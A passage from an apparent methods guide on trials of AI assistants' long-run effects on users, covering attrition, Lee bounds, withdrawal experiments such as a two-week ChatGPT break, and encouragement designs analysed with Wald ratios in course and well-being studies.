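Spillovers occur when one participant's assignment affects another participant's outcome. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), 77 students in a university mathematics course got an AI tutor after their first midterm exam, while 78 classmates waited until after the second. Classmates often do homework together, so some of the tutor's explanations may have reached students who were still waiting for it. That would make the tutor look less useful than it was.

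Competition has the opposite effect. If Ana uses an assistant to win a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in the holdout, the trial records a success in one group and a failure in the other, although the number of people in work hasn't changed. An assistant could show a large benefit in such a trial but have no effect on employment once everyone had it. Assigning whole classes or local job markets instead of individuals avoids much of this problem, but has the sample-size drawback described above.

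### Unequal dropout

Participants drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of users of the companion service Character.AI, began with 1,182 participants and had 439 left about a year later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people's interactions with AI over time, lists dropout as a standard weakness of long trials and adds that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging them.

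Dropout makes a trial less precise, and it can also bias the result if different numbers or kinds of people leave the two groups, which is called differential attrition. Suppose an assistant has no effect, and 50% of each group reach their goal. In the holdout, 80% of people answer the final survey, whether or not they reached their goal. In the access group, 90% of those who succeeded answer, but only 70% of those who failed do, because some of them are annoyed with the assistant and ignore the email. Among people who answer, 56% of the access group succeeded, against 50% of the holdout, so the assistant appears to raise the success rate by 6 percentage points. Comparing overall response rates would not reveal this bias, because the rate is 80% in both groups.

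When response rates do differ, analysts can calculate Lee bounds, which show how far the missing people could have shifted the result. If 90% of the access group and 80% of the holdout respond, the analyst discards the best-scoring ninth of the access group's answers to get a pessimistic estimate, then restores them and discards the worst-scoring ninth to get an optimistic one. The method assumes that access pushes everyone's willingness to answer in the same direction, which is false in the example above. Researchers do better to lose fewer people in the first place, by paying them or keeping the surveys short.

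### Six weeks of Flourish

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI models at the time. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges either to get the app for six weeks or to continue with the support their college already offered. They asked students with the app to use it at least two days a week.

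| Average score (range of scale) | With Flourish, start → week 6 | Without, start → week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | 18.93 → 19.38 | 18.48 → 17.21 |
| Negative affect (0–36) | 12.84 → 12.29 | 13.35 → 12.85 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.59 → 44.92 | 44.97 → 44.34 |

Positive affect, meaning feelings such as calm and cheerfulness, followed a better trend in the app group than in the control group (p = .020), mostly because it fell in the control group as the term went on. A before-and-after study of the app's users would have found little change and missed this difference. Negative affect, such as sadness and anger, fell by about half a point in both groups, and the difference in trend was practically zero (p = .93). The article's text gives that difference as b = 0.0008 and its results table gives 0.008, which fits the reported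 standard error. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably differ between the groups either. About 350 students answered in week 6, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.3 or more and could have missed a smaller benefit for depression.

Six of the eight main outcomes favored the app at the 5% level, with p-values between .020 and .047. None of the six meets the threshold of about .006 that a strict correction for eight tests would require, though six out of eight is still more than chance would usually produce. But all six are self-reports from students who knew whether they had the app, so demand effects could have raised every one. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without an active control group.

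Flourish Science Inc. built the app. Cachia and Zhao work for the company and sit on its board. The last author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The three other authors, who led recruitment and data collection at the colleges, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

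### Six months of Mindsurf

The Mexican trial was about four times as large and much longer, and its researchers had no financial interest in the app they tested, Mindsurf. The app combines a chatbot trained on cognitive behavioral therapy with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. Between April and December 2025, Angelucci and colleagues gave 983 women free access and had another 981 wait six months for it. Their main outcome was an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being.

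The intention-to-treat effect on this index was 0.31 standard deviations after one month, 0.32 after two and 0.25 after six. Across the three surveys, 50% of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression was also less common among women with access, which is some reassurance that the app was not making the most distressed women worse. Experts had forecast an effect of only about 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks.

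Without a control group, the app would have seemed to raise women's well-being by about 12 points after six months, on a scale from 0 to 100, when its estimated effect was 4.6 points. Both groups started at about 31, and the control group rose to 38 without the app, probably in part through regression to the mean.

Dropout is unlikely to explain the result. Between 94% and 95% of women answered the first two surveys and 82% answered the last, with no detectable difference between groups. Women with access were 9 percentage points less likely to answer the weekly mood questions, so the researchers calculated Lee bounds for those data. They also told a random subset of women the study's main hypothesis, and the measured effects did not grow, which is evidence against demand effects. But the control group was passive, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the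 exercises or of finally getting some help.

The effect lasted long after most women had stopped using the app. In the first week 82% of the access group used it, but by week 26 only 10% did. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that women had picked up habits, such as a sleep routine, that they could keep without the app. Women with access were also more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month (about 20% against 15%). An intention-to-treat effect covers all the consequences of offering access, including any extra therapy, but the researchers estimate that therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement.

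After three months, the researchers randomized the access group again and let half keep the full app for three more months. These women used it more but were no better off. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.16 to +0.10). The researchers conclude that the benefits didn't depend on continued use. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because only 22% of women were still active at three months, according to the researchers' summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026). If continued access had helped those women by 0.3 standard deviations and done nothing for the rest, the average benefit would have been about 0.07, which is inside the interval.

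The women who waited could presumably still use the other apps on their phones, so the trial compares Mindsurf with ordinary life in Mexico in 2025. For some of them, that may have included asking ChatGPT for advice.

### What AI developers have published

As of October 2026, no major AI developer appears to have published a long-run holdout of a general-purpose assistant that measures how users' lives turn out. Microsoft's Copilot experiment has the closest design. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) analyzes more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, and Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes a later version with 66 firms and six months of random assignment. However, the published results are about time spent on email and documents, and workers may spend the time they save with their families or on more work.

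OpenAI has supported randomized research too, but over shorter periods. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Bocconi University in which access to ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 students on an assignment. OpenAI has also developed tools with the University of Tartu and Stanford to measure lasting effects on learning, and says a randomized trial to validate them is under way. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes the company saying that some of its questions "may take years to answer well".

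Technology companies already have suitable methods. Wang and Baiocchi cite a 2015 design from online advertising that gives people a new treatment on different dates to measure how their response to ads changes with exposure. A developer with millions of users could easily fill two groups of 1,600 and use a similar design to study goal progress or regret. It would have to survey people who had stopped using its product or never had it, and get their consent. The section on ethics discusses consent.

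## Asking regular users to stop

A holdout needs people who don't yet use the assistant, and they are becoming scarce. Someone who had never tried a chatbot by 2026 probably differs from the average user in age, job or attitude, so a trial that gave them one would mainly measure its effect on late adopters. A month-long trial with beginners would also miss changes that take years, such as organizing a whole working day around an assistant.

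A withdrawal experiment avoids both problems. Researchers recruit people who already use assistants and randomly assign some of them to stop for a time. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford University, led a trial of this kind with ChatGPT users. She said that many earlier experiments had studied people starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to understand sustained use (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

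### The Facebook trials

Economists had already used this design on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose, and they still used Facebook much less after the trial ended.

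*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes. Both figures allow for people who logged back in, using a method the next section explains.

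These effects are smaller than the average of 0.11 in earlier, smaller experiments. The large trial also tracked phone use for some participants. About three-quarters of the time they freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The 2018 trial, which relied on participants' own reports of how they spent their time, had suggested a larger shift to life offline. This difference is a reason for caution about any trial in which people who have given something up report how much they socialize.

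### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao's team applied the design to AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a November 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 US adults to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to abstain for $40 a week. The two-week group could earn $80 and the one-day group $5.71.

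Participants installed the browser extension mentioned in the previous section. It blocked AI services and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone or another browser. Participants filled in five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires by the end of the two weeks, then a follow-up survey two weeks later. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, but Zhao and colleagues state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

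Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tests whether everyday help with work, shopping and information affects people's social lives.

The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. All rows except the last compare changes from the start of the study to the two-week break.

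| Outcome | Two-week group minus one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | .028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | .015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | .019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | .053 |
| Daily reports: social interactions | +0.15 | .007 |
| Daily reports: time spent socializing | +0.13 | .077 |
| Daily reports: time spent working | −0.05 | .576 |
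| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | .016 |

Zhao and colleagues write in the abstract that time spent socializing rose significantly. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant (as the table shows), but the gap grew significantly from day to day (p < .001).

A fall of 0.10 would move the median person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero. Dolan points out that the researchers planned a trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.30. Their estimate was more precise than that plan implies, partly because they used every survey instead of only the last one, but it still had to reach about 0.09 to be significant. If stopping reduces loneliness by 0.05, any significant fall in this trial would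 have overstated the effect by at least three-quarters.

Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly during or after the break, but this is weak evidence that they stayed the same. At follow-up, the two-week group was ahead by 0.08 on emotional state and 0.07 on well-being, and the intervals around both figures include gains as large as the fall in loneliness.

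The null result for emotional state also affects how much confidence the loneliness result deserves. Zhao and colleagues had registered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state before the trial, so they did not adjust either p-value for the other test. That is defensible, but a strict correction for two tests would require a p-value below .025, and the p-value for loneliness was .028.

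### Why the control group also stopped

Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI too, an idea they borrowed from the Facebook trial. Everyone in that trial joined a study about deactivation, accepted payment and went through the process of leaving, so the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. Members of a control group that carried on as normal could easily guess which group they were in, and they might then answer differently or lose interest.

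A one-day break preserves most of the contrast, since the groups still differ by 13 days. But if people benefit mainly from noticing on the first day how often they reach for ChatGPT, both groups get that benefit and it won't show up in the comparison.

The brief break can't remove demand effects from the two-week group. Someone on day 12 knows they have given up AI and may have expectations about how this should affect their social life. If participants had simply felt positive about everything, their emotional state should have improved too, but it didn't clearly improve. Participants who believed specifically that AI makes people lonely could still have produced the observed pattern.

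### Who finished the trial

The one-day control was also supposed to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but it didn't work very well. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% of the control group. In the Facebook trial, the gap was only about two percentage points. Money probably explains much of the difference, because controls had earned their small bonus after a day and then had only the survey fees to keep them interested.

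Stable differences between people who finish the study and people who drop out cause little bias, because the analysis compares changes from each person's starting point. Bias arises if people drop out for reasons related to changes in their loneliness. For example, controls whose social lives were improving may have been too busy to answer surveys. The remaining controls would then look lonelier than the full control group, and two weeks without AI would look more beneficial than it was.

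Dropout could create the whole difference of 0.10 only if the controls who left had improved by about 0.39 standard deviations more than those who stayed (0.10 divided by the 25.7% who left), assuming that dropout in the other group did not bias the result. That seems unlikely, though a gap half as large would account for half of the result. Lee bounds are less reassuring. Calculating them would involve discarding the best or worst 13.6% of answers in the two-week group. If starting scores explain half the variation in later ones, this would shift the estimate by about 0.18 in either direction, giving a range of −0.28 to +0.08, which includes zero. The Facebook trial had a much smaller gap in response rates, and its bounds for the main index excluded zero.

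Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers with a statistical method that uses everything each participant did report. As a check, they gave extra weight to people who finished but resembled those who left, and obtained similar estimates. Both methods assume that the recorded data capture whatever links leaving to loneliness, so neither can correct for something unrecorded, such as a new friendship.

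The loneliness result at follow-up has the same problem, and it is slightly worse. Of the original 306 people in the two-week group, 233 answered (76%), compared with 209 of the 319 controls (66%). The estimate is larger, at −0.16, but it comes from a different statistical model and its interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that the benefit grew.

### Who complied, and who agreed to take part

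In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished complied fully, as did 92% of the controls. The main analysis compares people by assigned group, whether or not they complied, so lapses in the two-week group probably pull the estimate towards zero. The next section explains how researchers scale up such estimates.

True compliance may have been lower. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone, but not the use of a rival assistant's phone app or a second ChatGPT account. Participants who did either would have gone undetected unless they admitted it, and some had a reason not to because $80 was at stake.

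The payment also determined who took part. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week. Those who refused may have needed ChatGPT for their jobs or had nobody else to ask for help. They probably had more to lose from two weeks without it, so stopping could be worse for regular users on average than the trial suggests. Random assignment can't fix this, because it happened after these people had refused. The section on ethics covers the worry that payment pressures people into taking part.

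Self-selection was even stronger in the Facebook trial. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 20,000 of them ended up in the main sample. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to resemble the wider user population, but they acknowledge that participants may still have differed from other users in unmeasured ways.

### What people reported, and how the researchers analyzed it

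Participants reported their own loneliness, socializing and working hours, but only their reports of AI use can be checked against a record. At follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the control group did, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. Just over half of the original participants also shared their ChatGPT usage data, which showed no detectable difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The usage data are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the reports could still be right. But people who have just completed a two-week break may also like to think that they have cut down, and the same tendency could affect their reports of seeing friends.

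Zhao and colleagues departed from their registered plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for starting scores. Their main analysis instead averages over all the surveys during the break and also adjusts for demographic characteristics. Averaging repeated measurements is reasonable because it reduces noise, but changing the model late, like choosing outcomes late, can let researchers settle on one that produces a significant result. Zhao and colleagues disclose the change and report that an analysis closer to the original plan, with weights for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. The new model is therefore unlikely to have created the effect. With a p-value of .028, though, the effect might not have been significant under the original plan.

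### Did people socialize instead of asking ChatGPT?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges with other people. If Ana asks ChatGPT for a recipe, she doesn't phone her mother for one. To test this, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Time spent socializing after one week accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 by the end, and satisfaction with social interactions for a fall of 0.054. These figures come from separate analyses and should not be added together.

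The researchers randomly assigned the break but not how much people socialized during it, so these estimates have the same weakness as the earlier comparison between people who followed GPT-4o's advice and people who didn't. Someone whose old friend moved back to town that week would see more people and feel less lonely whether or not they had ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and write only that social changes "may" help explain the result.

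Participants' accounts give the idea some support. In written answers from the two-week group, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Slightly more, 9.2%, credited having more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices, which might happen after a break from almost any app.

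Further support comes from a separate preprint by Chow, Saha and colleagues, described in iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*. They showed 248 office workers imaginary workplace scenarios. Workers were less inclined to ask colleagues for help, especially with brainstorming, when the scenario involved AI. These were intentions in made-up situations, so they show that displacement is plausible but not how often it happens.

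### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Suppose Ana needed 60 minutes a day to write her emails before she had an assistant, and needs 30 minutes with it. After two years she is out of practice, and when she stops using it she needs 80. A withdrawal experiment would measure a benefit of 50 minutes a day, although the assistant saved her only 30 when she started. The other 20 make up for skill she lost by using it.

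Lost habits can have the opposite effect. If Ana gradually stopped asking colleagues for advice, two weeks may be too short to rebuild those relationships. The trial would then find a small benefit from stopping even if the assistant had badly damaged her social life.

Stopping can also be unpleasant in itself. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes a report from a user who had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes users grieving after companies changed a chatbot's personality. Such distress would make an assistant look beneficial, because people would feel worse without it during the trial. Participants' emotional state did not get significantly worse in Zhao's trial, but people who expected the break to be painful could have turned down the $40.

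A break can also feel good because it is new. People may treat two weeks without AI as a personal challenge and make a point of seeing friends. If novelty were the only cause, the difference in socializing would probably have shrunk as the novelty wore off, but the difference grew. Two weeks may be too short for the novelty to fade, though.

Participants also knew when they would get their assistants back, so someone with a difficult report to write could put it off until then and have dinner with a friend instead. The two groups worked similar hours, but The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether the amount or quality of their work changed. The results may therefore omit the main drawback of giving up a productivity tool.

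Trials that asked people to start using a chatbot have produced mixed results. In the UBC trial, texting the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. In a month-long trial covered by Fortune (2026), people who typed personal stories to a chatbot enjoyed it but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than a control group, and spent less time with friends and family. Zhao's trial found effects in the same direction, but it involved mostly practical tasks rather than personal conversations, so neither trial can confirm the other's estimate.

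### What a longer trial would add

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning users to stop for one day, two weeks, two months or six months. The benefit should fade over the longer breaks if novelty explains the fall in loneliness, and grow if people slowly rebuild the habit of asking each other for help. Tests of writing or programming without AI could show whether lost skills return, and employers' records could show what happens to people's work once they can no longer put it off. Zhao and colleagues found larger falls in loneliness among people with older ChatGPT accounts (see the section on who benefits). A longer trial could check whether these people also take longer to adjust.

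Paying regular users $40 a week to give up AI for six months would cost $1,040 per person. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group, so payments to the six-month group alone would total about $1.7 million. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce that total, but people would probably want more than $40 a week to stop for that long, and more of them would cheat or drop out. Those who agreed would also be less typical of regular users than the people who gave up AI for two weeks.

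Even then, the trial would measure what happens when one person stops while everyone around them keeps using the assistant. Allcott and colleagues list the same limitation for their Facebook study. If Ana asks a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT, he may have time only because ChatGPT is doing some of his work. If the whole office stopped, he might be too busy, or he might ask Ana for help too.

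## Encouraging a random group to use the assistant

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who gets an email, a discount or a lesson about the assistant, and everyone in both groups remains free to use it or ignore it. Nobody is kept away from an assistant they want, as in a holdout, or paid to give up one they rely on, as in a withdrawal experiment. This suits a university or employer that can't realistically block ChatGPT. The drawback is that the encouragement changes the behavior of only some of the people who get it, and researchers can learn about the assistant's effects only from them.

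### Who responds to an email

Suppose researchers email a link to an assistant to a random half of 1,000 job-seekers. Each job-seeker belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do with and without the email:

| Type | With the email | Without the email |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Uses the assistant | Doesn't use it |
| Always-user | Uses it | Uses it |
| Never-user | Doesn't use it | Doesn't use it |
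| Defier | Doesn't use it | Uses it |

Ana is a complier if she would use the assistant for her applications after getting the reminder email, but would write them alone without it. A defier might be someone who was about to try the assistant until an official email about its risks put him off. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, point out that researchers cannot tell who the compliers are, because they see what each person does under only one assignment. For example, someone in the emailed group who uses the assistant could be a complier or an always-user.

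Researchers can still estimate the assistant's average effect on compliers if four assumptions hold, as explained in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026). The email must go to a random group. It must change use for at least some people, which researchers can check by counting users in each group. It must affect the outcome only by changing use (the exclusion restriction), so a never-user who deletes the email must do as well as if it had never arrived. There must also be no defiers (monotonicity).

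Write Z = 1 for people who get the email, D = 1 for people who use the assistant, and Y for the outcome. Let a be the share of always-users and c the share of compliers. Always-users use the assistant in both groups and never-users in neither, so under the exclusion restriction their average outcomes are the same in both groups and cancel. Only the compliers' difference remains:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = c × E[Y₁ − Y₀ | compliers]

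The email's effect on use gives the size of c:

E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] = (a + c) − a = c

Dividing the first line by the second gives the Wald ratio:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | compliers] = (effect of encouragement on the outcome) / (effect of encouragement on use)

If 20% of the job-seekers are always-users and 30% are compliers, half of the emailed group will use the assistant, compared with 20% of the others. If 53% of the emailed group find work, compared with 50% of the others, the assistant raised the compliers' rate of finding work by 3 / 0.30 = 10 percentage points.

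The same division works for a holdout. In the earlier example, access raised the success rate by 4.5 points, and half of the people with access used the assistant. Dividing 4.5 by one half gives 9 points, which is the true effect on users because nobody in the holdout could use the assistant, so every user was a complier. The Facebook and Instagram estimates in the previous section use the same method to adjust for people who logged back in. In Zhao's ChatGPT trial, 81% of the people who finished the two-week break complied fully. If partial compliers gained nothing, the method would turn the 0.10 fall in loneliness into about 0.12.

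Papazoglou and colleagues simulated trials in which people either took a treatment or didn't, and compared the Wald ratio with an analysis that dropped everyone who ignored their assignment. The Wald ratio was right on average in every scenario, but the other analysis was right only in special cases, such as when people ignored their assignments at random.

Defiers can give the ratio the wrong sign. Słoczyński and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 20% of people are compliers, and treatment improves their outcome by 1 on average. In the other, 10% are defiers, and treatment improves their outcome by 4 on average. Treatment helps both compliers and defiers, but the ratio is −2 because the defiers get their larger gains only when they receive no offer.

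### GPT-4 in a Stanford coding course

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports an encouragement trial in Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University. In spring 2023, the researchers offered GPT-4 to 3,581 students, chosen at random from the 5,831 who were still active after the first week. These students got an email and a new button on the course home page, both leading to a chat window inside the course. The other 2,250 got neither and had no access to the chat window. Nine days later, all students could take an optional exam.

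Of the students with the offer, 77.6% opened the email, but only 14.2% used the tool before the exam.

| Students | Number | Took the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Offered GPT-4 and used it | 510 | 62.4% |
| Offered GPT-4 and didn't use it | 3,071 | 41.1% |
| All students offered GPT-4 | 3,581 | 44.1% |
| Not offered GPT-4 | 2,250 | 48.4% |

In the randomized comparison, the offer of GPT-4 lowered exam participation by 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9), which remained significant after correction for the 15 tests in the paper. Homework completion in the final week fell by a similar amount. Among students who received the offer, however, users took the exam far more often than non-users. Comparing these two groups would wrongly suggest that GPT-4 increased motivation, because users were already keener and had attended more of the course's teaching sessions before the offer (1.75 out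 of a possible 2, against 1.64).

The Wald ratio for participation is −4.3 / 0.142, or about −30 points. Taken literally, it means that using GPT-4 made adopters 30 points less likely to take the exam, and that about 93% of them would have taken it without GPT-4. A rate that high is hard to believe, because fewer than half of the control group took the exam, and participation was only 58.2% even among students over 40, the age group with the highest rate.

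The offer more likely discouraged participation among students who never used GPT-4. If the tool had no effect on participation, a drop of 5 points among the 3,071 non-users would account for the whole difference. Their participation without the offer would then have been 46%, which is ordinary. But under this explanation the offer changed the outcome for people whose use it didn't change, which violates the exclusion restriction, so the estimate of −30 would not measure the effect of GPT-4 on anyone.

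Because of sampling error, the literal reading could still be correct. If the true effect of the offer were only −1.7 points, the adopters' rate without GPT-4 would have been about 74%, which is high but conceivable for keen students. If the effect were −6.9 points, the rate would have been 111%, which is impossible.

Słoczyński and colleagues describe formal checks that can show an instrument is invalid but, they emphasize, can't show that it is valid. Applied here, one of them requires that the share of students who neither used GPT-4 nor took the exam be at least as large in the control group as in the group with the offer. The shares were 51.6% and 50.5%, so the instrument passes by 1.1 points. But if the four assumptions held, those 1.1 points would be the adopters who would have skipped the exam without GPT-4. They would make up only about 7% of all adopters, which again leaves an implausible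 93% who would have taken the exam anyway.

To explain why an email about a free tool made students less likely to take the exam, Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer may have made them wonder whether learning to program was still worthwhile. The use of email was probably not the cause, since other new features announced in the same way had raised engagement in this course. Nearly half of the students had said that they wanted a programming job, and participation fell most clearly among students aged 23 to 40. The drop also seemed to vary by country, which the section on who benefits covers. Nie and colleagues also note that, among students with the offer, those who wanted a programming job took the exam slightly less often than the rest (43.4% against 44.7%). This is weak support for their explanation, because the same gap might exist without any offer.

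Another of their explanations is that some students discovered ChatGPT through the offer and then learned from it directly. The data would count those students as non-users although they were using an assistant heavily. The Wald ratio would then be wrong too, because its denominator would leave out some of the use that the offer caused. Only about 2% of respondents to a separate survey said they had used ChatGPT during the course, so this probably explains little of the drop.

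### Did adopters score higher?

The trial's most encouraging result is an estimated gain of 6.86 points out of 100 in adopters' exam scores, with a 90% interval of 0.30 to 14.13. The gain isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Nie and colleagues estimated it with the Wald method and considered the exclusion restriction reasonable for scores.

Scores exist only for the students who chose to take the exam. Among them, students with the offer averaged 87.0 and the control group 86.1. About 20% of the exam-takers with the offer had used GPT-4, so the ratio of the score difference to the share who used it is roughly 0.9 / 0.20 = 4.5 points. But the offer also changed who took the exam, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups of exam-takers comparable.

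Even if GPT-4 taught nobody anything, the offer could have raised the average exam score by discouraging some of the weaker students from taking the exam. About 9% of the students who would otherwise have taken the exam did not take it. If they would have averaged 77, ten points below the others, their absence would explain the whole 0.9-point difference. Scores had a standard deviation of about 19 points, so a gap of ten is quite possible.

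The estimate of 6.86 comes from an analysis that predicts absent students' scores from their age, earlier attendance and other records. The model was fitted to data from students who took the exam, so its predictions are right on average only if absent students would have scored as well as exam-takers with the same records. It also predicted individual scores poorly, with a typical error of about 19 points, roughly the standard deviation of the scores. The resulting estimates don't match either. With predicted scores filled in, the offer raised the average by 0.67 points, and dividing that by 0.142 gives 4.7, not 6.86.

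A cruder method is to give a zero to every student who missed the exam. The averages are then 38.4 with the offer and 41.7 without it, and the ratio is about −23 points. Nie and colleagues rightly reject this as a measure of learning, since hardly any of the absent students would have scored zero. But even the sign of the result depends on what one assumes about these students, who were the majority. Requiring everyone to take the exam would have reduced this uncertainty far more than a better prediction model could.

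### The cost of low uptake

Low uptake also means that an encouragement trial needs a larger sample, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of compliers. At 14.2% uptake, a trial needs 1 / 0.142², or about 50, times as many people as one in which everyone does as assigned. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 79,000 people per group instead of 1,600.

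A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias from violations of the exclusion restriction, and low uptake magnifies that bias too. If an email itself lowers everyone's outcome by one point, dividing by 0.142 turns this into a seven-point error in the assistant's estimated effect. If half the sample complied, the error would be two points.

Researchers can raise uptake with reminders, vouchers or training, but stronger encouragement is more likely to affect people directly. A $100 voucher for an assistant saves money for anyone who would have bought a subscription anyway, and a two-hour lesson on using AI to manage debt may persuade people to open their bills whether or not they use the assistant. Sending the control group an equally long message about something else removes the effect of getting attention. In the coding course, such a message would not have removed any effect of worries about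 AI and jobs, because the control group would have needed the same news about GPT-4 without access to it.

### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested two sets of emails in an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. He had built a version of ChatGPT from the course's lecture notes, problem sets and past exams. Under university rules, he could not withhold it from any student, so the whole class could open it from the course website.

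In the two days before the midterm, a random third of the students got three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Two months later, the researcher randomized the same class again, and about half the students got emails explaining how to use the assistant as a tutor before the final exam. The emails included prompts that students could paste into the assistant, such as one asking it to withhold the answer and guide the student one step at a time.

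| | Encouragement before the midterm | Guidance before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, control group | 51% | 49% |
| Effect on use | +11 points | +11 points |
| Effect on grade (standard deviations) | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| p-value for grade | .65 | .03 |

Encouragement brought in new users but had no detectable effect on grades, which is only weak evidence that the assistant was useless. Half the control group were already using it, so only about 11% of the class were compliers. The Wald estimate of the effect of use on their grades is 0.48 standard deviations, with a standard error of 1.04. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −1.6 to +2.5, which includes almost any effect a study aid could have.

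Counting people only as users or non-users also hides part of the emails' effect. The emails raised the average number of times that students reported using the assistant by 1.2. If new users accounted for the whole increase, each of them would have used it about 11 times in two days. More likely, some students who were already using the assistant used it more. That would break the exclusion restriction as well, because the emails would affect always-users' grades without changing whether they counted as users.

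The guidance result shows the problem. If the emails had worked only by turning non-users into users, the effect of use would have to be 0.22 / 0.11, or two standard deviations. That is implausibly large, so the emails probably improved the way existing users studied. Gallegos recognizes this and uses the emails to estimate the effect of seeing the guidance rather than the effect of use. The estimate is 0.39 standard deviations among students who saw the guidance because of the emails. Some students in the control group saw it too, including 17% who said someone had shared it with them.

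Even this doesn't show that tutoring by the assistant raised grades. Shortly before the final, the course's coordinators sent the guidance emails, which named topics to practice, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the logit and probit models. Students could have taken these as hints about the exam and revised the topics from a textbook. Gallegos accepts that the emails may have influenced study habits directly, and he describes his estimate as the effect of the whole package.

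The two experiments don't establish that guidance matters more than adoption, though his title implies it and the claim is plausible. The difference between their effects on grades is 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could easily have produced it. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have taken advice about it more seriously. A direct test would randomly assign students to encouragement, guidance or neither before the same exam.

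### Offering GitHub Copilot to software developers

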